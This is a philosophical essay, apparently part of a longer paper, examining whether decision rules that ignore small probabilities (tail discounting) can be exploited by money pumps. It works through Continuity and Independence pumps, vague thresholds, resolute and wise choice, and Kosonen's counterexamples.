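Tail discounting can remove the jump without a separate adjustment, depending on how it treats an outcome at the edge of the tail. In the simplest version, such an outcome counts either fully or not at all, so a 0.001 chance of $1 million is worth $1,000 and a slightly smaller chance is worth nothing. The exact version used in the earlier tests removes the jump by ignoring only the part of the outcome's probability that falls within the tail, as Beckstead and Thomas recommend.

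The following calculation is the author's own. Suppose a prospect pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing, where p is between 0.001 and 0.999. Trimming the upper end removes 0.001 from the chance of winning, and trimming the lower end removes 0.001 from the chance of getting nothing. The prospect is then worth

V = (p − 0.001) · x / 0.998

This is zero when p is 0.001 and rises smoothly from there. An agent with this rule would pay nothing to raise its chance of $1 million from 0.0009999 to 0.001, because it trims the whole chance in both cases. For an increase above the threshold, it would pay at most about 0.2% more than the increase's expected value, so the trader can't sell it the sound ticket for $999.

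*How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss 2022) proposes a similar rule that keeps the jump. It lowers unusually high utilities to a cap and raises unusually low ones to a floor, instead of removing them. The cap is the lowest value that the agent has only a negligible chance of exceeding. Pruss splits his threshold equally between the two ends, so the table uses a threshold of 0.002 to give 0.001 at each end.

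| Chance of $1 million | Expected utility | Naive discounting | Pruss's cap | Exact trimming | Gradual rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0009999 | $999.90 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.001 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.0010001 | $1,000.10 | $1,000.10 | $1,000.10 | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| 0.002 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $1,002 | $2,000 |

When the chance of winning is 0.001 or less, Pruss's cap is zero. As soon as the chance exceeds 0.001, the cap rises to $1 million and the agent counts the whole chance. Under exact trimming, the agent counts only the part above 0.001, so the gamble's value rises smoothly from zero, but the agent undervalues every long shot it counts. It values a 0.002 chance of $1 million at about half what an expected utility maximizer would.

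Kosonen lists tail discounting among the rules that violate Continuity when a probability exactly at the threshold counts, and Mixture Continuity when it doesn't. By the same calculation, exact trimming satisfies both axioms if the agent ranks prospects with finitely many outcomes by V alone. A small change in the mixture moves only a little probability across the cuts, so V can't change abruptly.

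But ranking by V alone violates statewise dominance, because exact trimming gives F and G the same value, $50.05. If the agent breaks the tie in favour of F, any mixture of F with nothing is still worth less than G, so Continuity fails again. The trader can therefore still persuade the agent to exchange a very slightly defective F for G. The agent also still shows Threshold Timidity, preferring a 0.0010001 chance of $1 to a 0.0009999 chance of $1 trillion, although it values the chance of $1 at only a hundred-thousandth of a cent. Exact trimming still violates Independence too, as the tests with mixed gambles showed.

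### Making the threshold vague

Beckstead and Thomas mention another possible remedy, which they credit to Peterson. The threshold could be vague, they note, just as it is vague which long shots are objectionable. Kosonen also notes this reply, but neither work examines it in detail, so it is worth testing on the defective ticket.

Suppose every value between 0.0009 and 0.0011 is an equally good way of making our agent's threshold precise. Raising the chance of $1 million from 0.0009999 to 0.001 is worth about $1,000 to the agent if the threshold falls between those two chances, a gap that covers one two-thousandth of the range. Otherwise the change is worth ten cents or nothing. An agent that averages over the possible thresholds would pay about 55 cents. Averaging makes its rule gradual, but it still pays more than five times the ten cents that the change adds to the gamble's expected value.

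The agent might instead pay only when a change is worth the price on every way of making the threshold precise. It would refuse to pay 50 cents for this change. But a trader could offer to raise the chance from 0.0009 to 0.0011. On every possible threshold, that raises the ticket's value to the agent from zero to $1,100, so the agent would pay $1,099 for an improvement worth $200 on average. It would refuse each of the 2,000 small steps at 50 cents, yet pay $1,000 for all of them together. Vagueness limits how badly the agent overpays, and the limit depends on the width of the vague range.

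Rethink Priorities points out that evidence about probabilities is often coarse. Outside lotteries and casinos, people can seldom tell a probability of 0.001 from one of 0.0009999, so a trader would rarely find two prospects that an agent could place on opposite sides of its threshold.

### What the agent gets for its money

Kosonen finds the Continuity Money Pump less worrying than the one based on Independence, where the agent pays for what it could have kept for free. In the Continuity pump, the agent gets something for its money, even if only an extra one-in-ten-million chance of winning. If the old ticket is void and the draw comes up, the agent is far better off for having paid.

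Gustafsson's argument for Continuity therefore relies on Limit Unexploitability, a principle that forbids paying a fixed amount when the chance of getting anything in return can be made as small as one likes. He allows that this may be less plausible than a ban on paying for what one could keep for free, though he still finds it compelling. He needs the principle because some agents violate Continuity without being open to a sure loss. His example is an agent that satisfies the other three axioms but gives absolute priority to the worst possible outcomes. He also grants that the argument is weaker against someone who regards one outcome as infinitely better than another. That concession doesn't apply to our agent, because it values $1 million at exactly a million times $1.

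An expected utility maximizer with no ceiling on utility is open to something similar. If Pascal's mugger offers it a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of a quintillion dollars, it will pay $999 and almost certainly get nothing. Its chance of benefiting is 100 million times smaller than the chance our agent buys for the same fee. Kosonen accepts that this, too, is arbitrarily close to exploitation. But she says the maximizer, unlike our agent, won't pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in probability. If the mugger's chance of telling the truth falls by half, he has to double his promise to collect the same fee. The trader who sells our agent a sound ticket can make the improvement in probability as small as he likes without raising the prize.

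That difference disappears once infinite payoffs are possible. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that a fanatical agent must then keep looking for tiny differences in the probability of infinite value and act on them. Such an agent would pay any finite fee for any increase in that probability, however small. A discounter can ignore such differences when the probabilities are below its threshold, but it faces the same problem if it gives infinite value a non-negligible probability.

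## Choosing a defence: commitment, limits on plans or a movable threshold

In the Independence pump, our agent holds a B ticket, which pays $100 if the unlikely event E happens. The agent pays a cent to stop itself from later swapping the $100 for gamble A, a 0.5 chance of $1,000. A defender of thresholds has to stop the swap, forbid the payment or change what the tickets are worth to the agent.

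### How commitment stops the pump

McClennen (1990) defends resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. A resolute agent carries out the plan it judged best at the start, as long as nothing unexpected happens. Our agent's best plan is to refuse to pay and to keep the $100 if E happens. If it is sure to carry out this plan, it has no reason to pay to prevent the swap. But if E happens, it must turn down a gamble that it then values at five times what it holds. Kosonen thinks a discounter could accept that.

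According to Rabinowicz, McClennen thought that money pumps work only against myopic choosers. Foresight does protect our agent from the dean's three trades, but in the Independence pump the agent pays because of its foresight. There is a similar dispute about risk-weighted expected utility theory, which includes tail discounting as an extreme case. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak restates her claim that both foresight and commitment can vindicate her agents' choices over time, and she replies to Rachael Briggs, who denies that foresight can do this. The Independence pump supports Briggs's view, at least for tail discounters.

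In a comment on one of his essays, Pruss explains why commitment works in general. Suppose a scheme led the agent to follow plan Y when it could have followed plan X, which does at least as well in every state and better in some. If the agent's valuation respects dominance, it values X above Y, so it would have adopted X or something better. Since it carries out whatever plan it adopts, it can't end up following Y.

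This argument requires a valuation that respects dominance. Tail discounting respects dominance if the agent breaks ties by expected utility, but naive discounting doesn't. A resolute naive discounter would still take the deal that leaves it worse off in every state, because being resolute only makes it follow its own bad ranking of the options.

Commitment also covers only the offers that the agent foresees. In Discounter's Ruin, the agent can keep staking its winnings on a new gamble. A resolute agent that knows about the chain plays the first gamble and keeps the $10 if it wins, however many gambles follow. An agent with foresight but no commitment would refuse even the first gamble in a chain of four. But if the second gamble comes as a surprise, the resolute agent has no plan for it and accepts.

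A plan can be a bad bargain even if no other plan dominates it. In Pruss's deal, the agent can pay two cents for a contract that may oblige it to play a bad gamble. It can later cancel for a one-cent fee and get the two cents back. An agent with foresight doesn't sign. A resolute tail discounter signs and never cancels, because it values the contract at 3.3 cents. The contract's expected value is minus 53 cents, so the trader makes about 55 cents on average, including the two-cent price. The trader would make only one cent if the agent signed and then cancelled.

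### What it takes to keep a plan

Gustafsson asks how an agent could keep to a plan that it now prefers to break. He finds six accounts in the literature and rejects each as a reply to money pumps. The accounts are easiest to judge when E has happened and our agent, which planned to keep the $100, could have A instead.

On the simplest account, the agent keeps the $100 although it prefers A. Gustafsson replies that the agent's preferences already cover everything it cares about, so acting against them is irrational. A defender may say that the agent does better with this plan than without it. That was a good reason before E happened, when the agent's other prospects were a B ticket less a cent and an A ticket, but now the agent is comparing only $100 with A.

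Adopting the plan may change the agent's preferences, so that it comes to prefer the $100. Gustafsson answers that the original preferences still look irrational if the agent has to give them up to escape exploitation. Alternatively, adopting the plan may make the agent unable to choose A, but this conflicts with how planning seems to work, since people can abandon their plans. Gustafsson adds that both accounts introduce an option that was not in the trader's scheme. For Odysseus, sailing past the Sirens with ropes was a different option from sailing past them without. If the scheme did let the agent bind itself or revise its preferences, the trader could attach a cost high enough to make doing so unattractive.

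The agent might instead care about keeping its plans, or about not being money-pumped. Some writers treat this as a second-order preference, and others build it into the outcomes, so that "$100 and I kept my plan" differs from "$100". Gustafsson says that an agent's overall preferences should already include any such concern, and that the concern is irrational because the reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply and whatever the agent could have had earlier is now a sunk cost.

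Gustafsson considers an apparent counterexample from Mark Machina, in which a mother has one treat and two children. She would rather flip a coin than choose a child herself, and after the coin lands she wants to respect the result, so her past seems to matter to her. Gustafsson replies that she cares about fairness, and that a child getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from a child getting it unfairly. Our agent can't use a similar defence, because it cares only about dollars.

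The last account has the agent keep its plan unless it prefers to break it. This doesn't help here, because our agent clearly prefers A.

Gustafsson's objections rely on Decision-Tree Separability, which a resolute agent rejects. *Do Dynamic-Choice "Exploitation" Arguments Justify the Standard Rationality Axioms of Decision Theory?* lists it as one of two implicit premises that McClennen identified and questioned in exploitation arguments. McClennen's supporters can say that Gustafsson assumes what they deny, although Gustafsson's remarks about sunk costs give the principle some independent support. Kosonen's objection is harder for a discounter to set aside, because it concerns what resolve would require of discounters in particular.

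### A plan with a 49% risk

Her counterexample adds a possible loss. Suppose the agent holds a ticket that pays one cent with probability 0.998. With probability 0.002, the ticket instead turns into gamble R, which loses $1 million with probability 0.49 and otherwise gains one cent. If that happens, the agent can hand R back to the trader and neither gain nor lose anything. Before anyone knows whether the ticket will turn into R, the trader also offers, for a small fee, an identical ticket without the right to hand R back.

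The agent will hand R back if it can, because it values R at about −$490,000 and having nothing at $0. At the start, however, the plan to keep R has only a 0.002 × 0.49 = 0.00098 probability of losing $1 million, and the agent ignores that probability.

| Plan | Chance of losing $1 million | Chance of gaining one cent | Value to a tail discounter | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep R | 0.00098 | 0.99902 | 1 cent | −$979.99 |
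| Hand R back | 0 | 0.998 | 0.999 cents | 0.998 cents |

An agent with foresight knows that it would hand R back, so it pays for the ticket that removes its right to do so. The fee can be at most about a thousandth of a cent, or about $1 if the trader replaces each one-cent gain with a gain of $1,000. Either way, the agent pays to expose itself to a risk that an expected utility maximizer would pay $980 to avoid.

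A resolute agent avoids the fee by planning to keep R. If the ticket turns into R, the agent must accept a 49% risk of losing $1 million when it could walk away for free. If a million separate agents followed this plan, about 980 of them would lose $1 million each, and about 1,020 would gain a cent they would otherwise have missed. Kosonen says that no reasonable theory recommends keeping R, and she points out that the loss can be arbitrarily large.

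The risk can be higher than 49%. If the ticket turns into R with probability 0.00101, and R then loses $1 million with probability 0.99, the overall chance of the loss is 0.0009999. A tail discounter ignores that chance and plans to keep R. In Kosonen's main example, the risk is below one half so that the example also works against state discounters, who would otherwise ignore the state in which R gains a cent.

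This separates discounters from other people who violate Independence. To keep to a plan, someone with the Allais pattern might have to give up a certain $1 million for an even chance of $3 million. That is uncomfortable, but plenty of reasonable people would do it, whereas nobody would take R. Kosonen concludes that money pumps should trouble discounters even if people with Allais preferences can escape them by being resolute.

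A discounter could reply that the agent will hardly ever have to keep such a promise. With Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, the ticket would turn into R only about once in a quadrillion times. The plan's expected loss is therefore tiny if the loss itself is of ordinary size, but this rarity gives an agent that does end up holding R no reason to keep it.

Giving up resolute choice doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the trader lets the agent lock in the choice of R at the start for free. Kosonen observes that an agent without resolve would accept, because it values the plan to keep R more than the plan to hand R back. She thinks this is irrational whether or not anyone exploits the agent.

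She also notes a possible answer, which is that calling the lock-in irrational may beg the question by just repeating the claim that the agent's original preference is irrational. This answer seems right about the lock-in. At that point the chance of losing $1 million is 0.00098, and anyone who accepts our agent's threshold has already agreed to ignore such a chance. The answer works less well for the resolute agent holding R. The risk is then 490 times the threshold, and R is worth about −$490,000 by the agent's own rule, so a critic can object without assuming that small probabilities matter.

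### Refusing free information

The lock-in also means that the agent chooses without waiting to learn whether its ticket has turned into R. Kosonen finds that agents who violate Independence avoid free information in this way, and she cites Peter Wakker's 1988 paper *Non-expected utility as aversion to information*.

A household version shows what this can cost. Suppose the agent's boiler has a 0.002 chance of a hidden defect, and a defective boiler has a 0.49 chance of exploding and doing $1 million of damage. An inspector offers to check the boiler for free. If the inspector finds the defect, a $5,000 repair will remove the danger.

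If nobody inspects the boiler, the chance of an explosion is 0.00098, so the agent ignores it. If the inspector finds the defect, the agent will count the 49% risk and pay for the repair. It sees the inspection as a 0.002 chance of spending $5,000, which a tail discounter values at about −$5. The agent sends the inspector away and would pay up to $5 to keep him out. For an expected utility maximizer, the inspection reduces the expected loss from $980 to $10.

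A resolute agent can safely let the inspector in, because it plans not to repair the boiler whatever he finds. But then it has to keep a boiler that it knows has a 49% chance of exploding.

### Rules against bad plans

Other proposals leave the agent's later choices alone and restrict what it may do now. Kosonen starts with self-regulation, which Arif Ahmed proposed for agents with circular preferences. Under this rule, an agent should, if it can, avoid any option that may lead through rational choices to an outcome it wouldn't choose if it could pick any outcome directly.

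This helps the professor from the earlier example. In the Upfront Money Pump, he pays a fee to keep his full professorship. But he would never choose the full professorship less a fee when he could have it for nothing, so self-regulation forbids the payment. He ends up as an associate professor, which he likes less than being a full professor less the fee, but the dean gets no money.

Ahmed designed the rule for schemes that don't involve chance, so Kosonen extends it from outcomes to plans. The agent must avoid, if possible, any option that may lead it to follow a plan it wouldn't pick from the full list. In the Independence pump, our agent would pick only the plan of refusing to pay and keeping the $100. If it pays, it follows a different plan, and if it refuses, it will swap, which is a third plan. Both options lead to a plan it wouldn't pick, so the rule gives no guidance, and the agent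 pays. In the boiler case the rule does give guidance, but it requires the agent to refuse the inspection.

Kosonen next tries a narrower rule that forbids only options that may lead the agent to pay for a plan it could keep for free. Under this rule, our agent cannot pay the cent, so it refuses and swaps the $100 for A if E happens. In the pump with losses, it refuses the fee and hands R back if it gets the chance. The rule therefore blocks both schemes without making the agent keep R.

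Kosonen's answer is the Three-Way Independence Money Pump. Our agent now starts with an A ticket, and the trader gives it three options:

- Keep the A ticket.
- Buy a B ticket for one cent. If E happens, the trader will offer to swap the winnings for A.
- Buy a B ticket for two cents, with no later offer.

The agent knows that it would make the swap, so the one-cent purchase would leave it with an A ticket less a cent, which it values at minus one cent. It values the A ticket at nothing and the two-cent purchase at about three cents, so it spends two cents on something it could have had for one. The rule allows this because the agent started with an A ticket and so couldn't have kept a B ticket for free.

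A broader rule forbids options that may lead the agent to pay more for a plan than it had to. This excludes the two-cent purchase, because the agent could buy the same ticket for one cent and keep the winnings. It also excludes the one-cent purchase, because the agent would end up with its original ticket and one cent less. With both purchases excluded, the agent keeps its A ticket and loses nothing.

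Kosonen finds this rule hard to justify. It forbids a plan the agent values at three cents because a better one exists, and then lets the agent follow a plan it values at nothing. She asks why it would be irrational to overpay but not to end up with something even worse.

In these examples, though, the agent ends up where an expected utility maximizer would. The maximizer would also refuse to pay, take A over $100 and hand R back. The two agents agree because the probabilities are large at each of those later choices. An outsider might recommend the broader rule to a discounter because it leads to the same result as maximizing expected utility, but the discounter can't adopt the rule for that reason, since it sees no value in the A ticket it would end up with.

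Kosonen points out that a trader can also get round the rule by changing the probabilities slightly. Suppose that, in the original pump, the agent's ticket has a 0.0015 chance of paying and the replacement has a 0.0015001 chance. The replacement might now pay when the original wouldn't, so buying it is not strictly worse than keeping the original, and neither rule forbids the trade. The agent pays a cent for an improvement worth a thousandth of a cent on average. This is milder than a sure loss, because the agent gets something for its money, but the trader can make the improvement as small as he likes.

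### Rabinowicz's middle way

In *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995), Rabinowicz proposed wise choice, a policy between foresight and commitment (resolute choice), and he returned to it in *Between Sophistication and Resolution* (2020). Wise choice assumes neither Separability nor Reduction to Normal Form. Foresight assumes Separability, so the agent's past plans don't affect what it should do later. Resolute choice rejects Separability but assumes Reduction to Normal Form, so it treats a series of choices as a single choice between plans, as if the order of events made no difference.

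A wise chooser works backward from the last choice, like an agent with foresight. But it predicts that choice from what it would prefer when it got there, given its earlier choices and plans, not just from what it prefers now. In the Independence pump, our agent would ask whether it would still want A after refusing to pay the cent and planning to keep the $100. If that plan would make it prefer the money, it can safely refuse, but if it would still want A, it pays.

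Wise choice therefore protects a discounter only if its preferences would adjust. This seems possible when the agent is choosing between $100 and a gamble on $1,000. It is much less plausible for R, because the agent would have to come to prefer a 49% risk of losing $1 million to walking away. A wise chooser that was honest about its preferences would predict that it would hand R back, so it would pay the fee. It would avoid the terrible choice that resolve requires, but it would not be protected from exploitation.

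Rabinowicz concludes that one can redescribe the decision problem so that wise choice becomes ordinary foresight, but that doing so has drawbacks and limits. For our agent, the new description would have to treat keeping a plan as part of the outcome, and Gustafsson's objections would apply again.

### Valuing a gamble stage by stage

Our agent could also value the last stage first and use that value as the prize for the stage before, instead of working out the overall probability of each final outcome. A is worth $500 once E has happened, so the agent treats the A ticket as a 0.0015 chance of a prize worth $500. A tail discounter values that at about 25 cents and the B ticket at five cents, so it refuses to pay. It also hands R back, turns down the three-way offers and lets the inspector in.

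But this method removes much of the protection the threshold was meant to give. Pascal's mugger could replace a single chance of one in 10 quadrillion with eight draws, all of which must succeed, each with a probability of 0.01. Each probability is above the threshold, so the agent would value the mugger's promise at about 44% of its expected value. The mugger would need to promise only a little more than twice as much as he would to an expected utility maximizer.

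The method also makes the agent vulnerable again to the scheme with 10,000 small risks. An agent with foresight accepts only two of these risks, but an agent that values one stage at a time ignores the loss at every stage and accepts all 10,000.

*Dynamic Choice and Nonexpected Utility* (1998) reports a limit on theories in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank, as it does in tail discounting. If an agent values each stage of a decision tree this way and meets a condition called sequential consistency, it can depart from expected utility theory in at most one stage. An agent that accepted this limit could use its threshold in only one stage, and the mugger could put his long shot in another.

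### Setting the threshold for each decision

Nicholas Smith's version of the rule allows an agent to ignore sufficiently small probabilities in each decision, and lets the threshold vary from one decision to another. Our agent could therefore use 0.001 most of the time and a lower threshold when it meets the trader.

With a threshold of 0.0005 in the Independence pump, a tail discounter values the A ticket at about 25 cents and the B ticket at about 10 cents. It refuses to pay, and swaps the $100 for A if E happens. The same threshold makes it hand R back and accept the boiler inspection. The threshold also helps with the defective ticket, which has a 0.0009999 chance of paying $1 million. If the agent counts both that chance and the sound ticket's 0.001, it pays only about ten cents to exchange the defective ticket for the sound one.

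The agent has to choose its threshold after it has seen the offers, because a trader who learns the threshold beforehand can design a money pump around it. Any finite set of offers has a smallest probability, so the agent can always avoid exploitation by setting its threshold below that. But then it ignores none of the probabilities in the offers and maximizes expected utility.

The mugger's offer is finite too, so the agent will have to pay the mugger unless it has some reason to count small probabilities when a trader might exploit it but ignore them when a mugger makes a promise. Smith's permission is more useful in the Pasadena and St. Petersburg games. They have infinitely many outcomes, so an agent with a probability threshold will still ignore some of them, however low the threshold is.

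Moving the threshold can also create circular preferences. Suppose a naive discounter compares three options:

- X is a 0.0009999 chance of $1 million.
- Y is a 0.001 chance of $1 million, for a fee of $1.
- Z is a certain $500.

The agent lowers its threshold to 0.0005 to compare X with Y, because it doesn't want to overpay for a tiny improvement. It values X at $999.90 and Y at $999, so it prefers X. For the other comparisons it goes back to 0.001. At that threshold Y is worth $999 and X is worth nothing, so the agent prefers Y to Z and Z to X. The dean could exploit these circular preferences. The agent can avoid them by treating linked choices as one decision with one threshold. But it then has to decide which choices are linked, which is the problem it already faced when judging similar choices together.

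Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, describes a similar difficulty for people who think you should respond to vague evidence with a range of probabilities. Suppose your evidence about rain supports only a range from 10% to 80%. One bet loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 otherwise. A second bet wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 otherwise. Taking both gains you $5 whether or not it rains, yet many rules for acting on such ranges let you refuse each bet, and so refuse both.

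You could avoid this by betting as if the probability were 45%, the midpoint. But a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then have to be worth exactly $45 to you, although the range was meant to reflect evidence too vague to support an exact figure. Elga says this defeats the purpose of having a range. A threshold that falls whenever a trader might exploit the agent has the same defect, since the agent wanted a threshold so that it could refuse long shots, even those offered on purpose.

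The table below assumes a tail discounter that knows every offer in advance. It leaves out the defective ticket because, as Kosonen notes, neither resolve nor the rules about plans help with a single trade. Only a different or gradual threshold changes that result.

| Defence | 10,000 small risks | Original pump | Pump with losses | Three-way pump | Free inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight alone | Accepts two | Pays a cent | Pays the fee | Overpays by a cent | Refuses |
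| Resolute choice | Accepts two | Keeps the B ticket for free | Pays no fee but must keep R | Buys the B ticket for one cent and keeps it | Can accept, but won't repair |
| Self-regulation for plans | Accepts two | No guidance, so pays | No guidance, so pays | No guidance, so overpays | Refuses |
| Avoiding exploitable plans | Accepts two | Doesn't pay; swaps for A | Doesn't pay; hands R back | Overpays by a cent | Refuses |
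| Avoiding dominated plans | Accepts two | Doesn't pay; swaps for A | Doesn't pay; hands R back | Keeps the A ticket | Refuses |
| Wise choice | Accepts two | Pays unless its preference adjusts | Almost certainly pays | Overpays unless its preference adjusts | Refuses unless its preference adjusts |
| Stage-by-stage valuation | Accepts all | Doesn't pay; swaps for A | Doesn't pay; hands R back | Keeps the A ticket | Accepts, and repairs if necessary |
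| Threshold lowered to 0.0005 or less | Accepts none if low enough | Doesn't pay; swaps for A | Doesn't pay; hands R back | Keeps the A ticket | Accepts, and repairs if necessary |

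## Judging whether exploitability counts against the rule

Every defence of our agent has a drawback. With foresight, the simplest defence, the agent still pays a cent for a ticket it already holds. A critic who wants to conclude that ignoring small probabilities is irrational needs to show more than the loss of a cent. That conclusion also invites a comparison with the alternatives, since some of them lose money too.

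### From a lost cent to an irrational preference

The definition of a money-pump argument that Gustafsson gives makes the steps easy to separate:

1. In some possible situation, an agent that has certain preferences but is otherwise rational pays for something it could have kept for free, although it knows the whole series of offers in advance.
2. Preferences that can lead an otherwise rational agent to do this are irrational.
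3. So these preferences are irrational.

The Independence pump establishes the first step for a tail discounter, provided that an "otherwise rational" agent looks ahead, will pay something for what it prefers, and disregards parts of the decision tree it can no longer reach. A defender who rejects one of these conditions can blame the loss on that condition instead of on tail discounting. McClennen does this when he says that an agent should keep to its plan.

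Even if the argument succeeds, it would show only that ignoring small probabilities is the wrong way to refuse Pascal's mugger. An agent with a low enough ceiling on its utility also refuses him, and it satisfies Independence, so the argument doesn't show that anyone should pay. It also doesn't show that discounters will lose money, because it requires only that a trader could exploit them. Nor does it cover the defective ticket, because there the agent gets a slightly better chance of winning for its $999.

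### Adding up separate trades

In *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps* (1986), Frederic Schick questioned whether an agent must value a series of trades at the sum of their separate values. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens, although the agent finds each one acceptable. If the agent doesn't have to add up the separate values, it can accept each bet and still reject the set. Levy's *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (2014) reports that Schick also thought a professor with circular preferences might "get the drift" after two trades and refuse the third. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* counts Schick among the critics of the Dutch book argument and replies that the argument has more value than most of them think.

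A discounter has to agree with Schick that the value of several gambles together need not equal the sum of their separate values. Suppose two tickets cover different numbers in the same draw, and each has a 0.00075 chance of paying $1,000. A tail discounter values either ticket alone at nothing, but both together at 50 cents. Similarly, it can value each of 10,000 small risks at $1 but the whole series at a loss of millions. These valuations are consistent because its rule doesn't require them to add up.

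This helps with the series of small risks but not with the Independence pump, where the agent compares three complete plans, giving each a single value, instead of adding up separate trades. The only assumption about the fee is that a B ticket minus a cent is worse than a B ticket. The agent also can't discover the scheme halfway through, because it knew about both offers from the start.

### Whether the better plan was available

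Another objection is that the agent never had the option of keeping its ticket for free. It can refuse to pay the cent, but it can't make its later self keep the $100 if the unlikely event E happens, so paying is its best option. Gustafsson attributes this objection to several writers, including Buchak.

He accepts that the first choice seems rational given the agent's preferences, but he criticises the preferences themselves because they put the better plan out of reach. This answer fits our agent well. Nobody stops it from keeping the $100, and nothing happens between the two choices except that it learns about E, a possibility it had already considered.

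Brian Hedden defends such agents by comparing them with the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each prisoner does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. An agent's earlier and later selves might harm each other in the same way without either being irrational. Gustafsson replies that the prisoners want different things, while the selves in a money pump have the same preferences. Our agent's two selves have the same utilities and threshold, and differ only in that the later one knows more. Without the threshold, they would agree about the swap.

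Some philosophers go further and deny that rationality places any requirements on how choices at different times fit together. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, think the argument can do without such requirements and instead be about what the agent endorses doing in hypothetical situations. Our agent endorses keeping the $100 when it considers the whole plan, but endorses swapping it when it considers the case in which E has happened.

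### Finding the defect without a trader

If exploitation is a symptom of a defect, we should be able to describe the defect without mentioning a trader. The philosopher David Lewis took this view of Dutch books, in a passage that Levy quotes. Lewis thought that an agent vulnerable to a Dutch book holds contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, which is irrational whether or not anyone exploits it.

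Levy examines Gustafsson's 2013 attempt to find such a defect in circular preferences. Gustafsson argued that the professor is in trouble even if he chooses only once from all three contracts, because whichever one he picks, he will prefer another. Levy replies that someone's preferences between pairs of options don't settle what they prefer when all the options are available. His example is John Broome's Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to Rome. Maurice thinks that staying at home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. Offered all three, he can happily choose Rome. Levy concludes that neither version of the argument shows that circular preferences are defective.

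A tail discounter doesn't even have this problem, since it has a clear favourite among the three plans in the Independence pump. Its defect, if it has one, concerns how its preferences respond to information. Russell and Isaacs illustrate this with a test from Frank Arntzenius. Suppose a friend who shares your beliefs and values then learns something more. The friend can't tell you what it is but can advise you what to do. Arntzenius says that surely you should follow the advice.

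Our agent won't always do so. Suppose it must choose between a B ticket, which pays $100 if E happens, and an A ticket, which gives a 0.5 chance of $1,000 if E happens and now also pays one cent if E doesn't happen. The agent's friend learns whether E has happened.

| | Improved A ticket | B ticket | Friend's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| E has happened | $500 | $100 | Take A |
| E has not happened | 1 cent | 0 | Take A |
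| Agent's value before learning | 1 cent | 5.01 cents | |

The agent knows without asking that the friend will recommend the A ticket either way, but still takes the B ticket. It also violates what Arntzenius calls Piaf's maxim, the principle that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting a decision.

Lewis's diagnosis fits this case fairly well. A transaction's value to an agent normally can change when the agent learns more. But our agent thinks swapping B for A is a bad idea, while knowing that it will think the opposite whatever it learns. This conflict exists even though nobody has charged the agent a fee, so it can't answer the criticism by avoiding traders.

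However, this criticism depends on the Independence axiom. Someone who rejects that axiom on principle may also accept that more information can make a decision worse. Russell and Isaacs note that Buchak accepts this about her own theory, though she calls it "somewhat unpalatable". A defender of thresholds could do the same, but would then have to explain why a probability of 0.00075 justifies ignoring advice that the agent knows is better informed than its own judgement.

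### Refusing to deal

A more practical objection is that few people run money pumps, and anyone who meets one can walk away. Lewis himself observed that there aren't many cunning bookmakers around. This is a good reason not to worry much about ruin, but it doesn't answer an argument that requires only that such a trader could exist.

Walking away is also hard for our agent because, if E happens, it has to turn down a trade that it values at $400. A policy of never dealing with such people would protect it only if it kept to the policy after E happened, which again requires resolute choice. Some of its losses also involve no trader, as when it turned away the boiler inspector, who wanted nothing from it.

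Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, suggests that an agent that is competent in logic and mathematics, and wants to be better off, can be exploited only if it is "disunified", meaning that it decides each issue separately instead of choosing one plan for all of them. An agent that looks ahead can still be disunified, because it predicts its later decisions without settling them in advance. Money pumps therefore support the conditional advice that an agent should satisfy the axioms if it intends to make its decisions one at a time.

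Rabinowicz thinks this makes schemes spread over time more compelling than schemes that make all their offers at once. An agent can fairly easily consider simultaneous offers together, but binding itself to a plan can be difficult or impossible. Isaac Levi took nearly the opposite view. According to Rabinowicz, he first held that only the arguments about simultaneous offers were valid, and later seemed to reject those too.

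On Levi's earlier view, the Independence pump has no force against a tail discounter. A naive discounter would still have a problem, because it can choose a deal that is worse in every state when both deals are available. On Rabinowicz's view, a tail discounter can keep its threshold if it unifies its decisions. Unifying decisions is merely inconvenient for most agents, but for a discounter it can mean keeping a gamble with a 49% chance of losing $1 million when it could walk away for free, so the conditional advice is hard to escape.

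### Timid, reckless or intransitive

A defect in discounting doesn't show that another theory is better. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of the value of prospects has at least one of three unattractive properties. One is timidity, the willingness to pass up any increase in a payoff, however large, to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. The others are recklessness, which is nearly the same as fanaticism, and non-transitivity.

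The proof generalizes the devil's offers. It starts with a payoff that is certain. If the theory isn't timid, one can always lower the probability slightly and raise the payoff enough to make the prospect better. A finite number of such steps reaches any positive probability. If the theory is also transitive, the last prospect is better than the first, which makes the theory reckless.

Expected utility theory is reckless if utility is unbounded and timid if it is bounded. Tail discounting is timid but transitive. Some other versions of discounting, such as pairwise state discounting, are both timid and intransitive.

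The discounter's timidity can make it give up a lot of expected value even when the payoffs are unlikely to begin with. Beckstead and Thomas make this point with a raffle that saves lives, adapted here to our agent. One ticket has a 0.00101 chance of paying $1,000. A second ticket wins exactly when the first does, and then has a 99% chance of paying $1 trillion and otherwise pays $999. A tail discounter prefers the first ticket because it trims a probability of 0.001 from the top of each prospect, which removes the whole chance of $1 trillion and leaves it comparing $1,000 with $999. It gives up about $1 billion in expected value to avoid a chance of about one in 100,000 of getting a dollar less.

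In the three-way choice, anyone who refuses to be reckless must accept timidity or intransitivity. Timidity doesn't by itself lead to a sure loss, because a timid agent with a ceiling on its utility never has to pay for what it could keep for free. Intransitivity, by contrast, can produce the circular preferences that the dean exploited.

### The losses of an unbounded maximizer

An expected utility maximizer with unbounded utility avoids the Independence money pump. But it pays Pascal's mugger, and Russell and Isaacs show that it can also lose money for certain.

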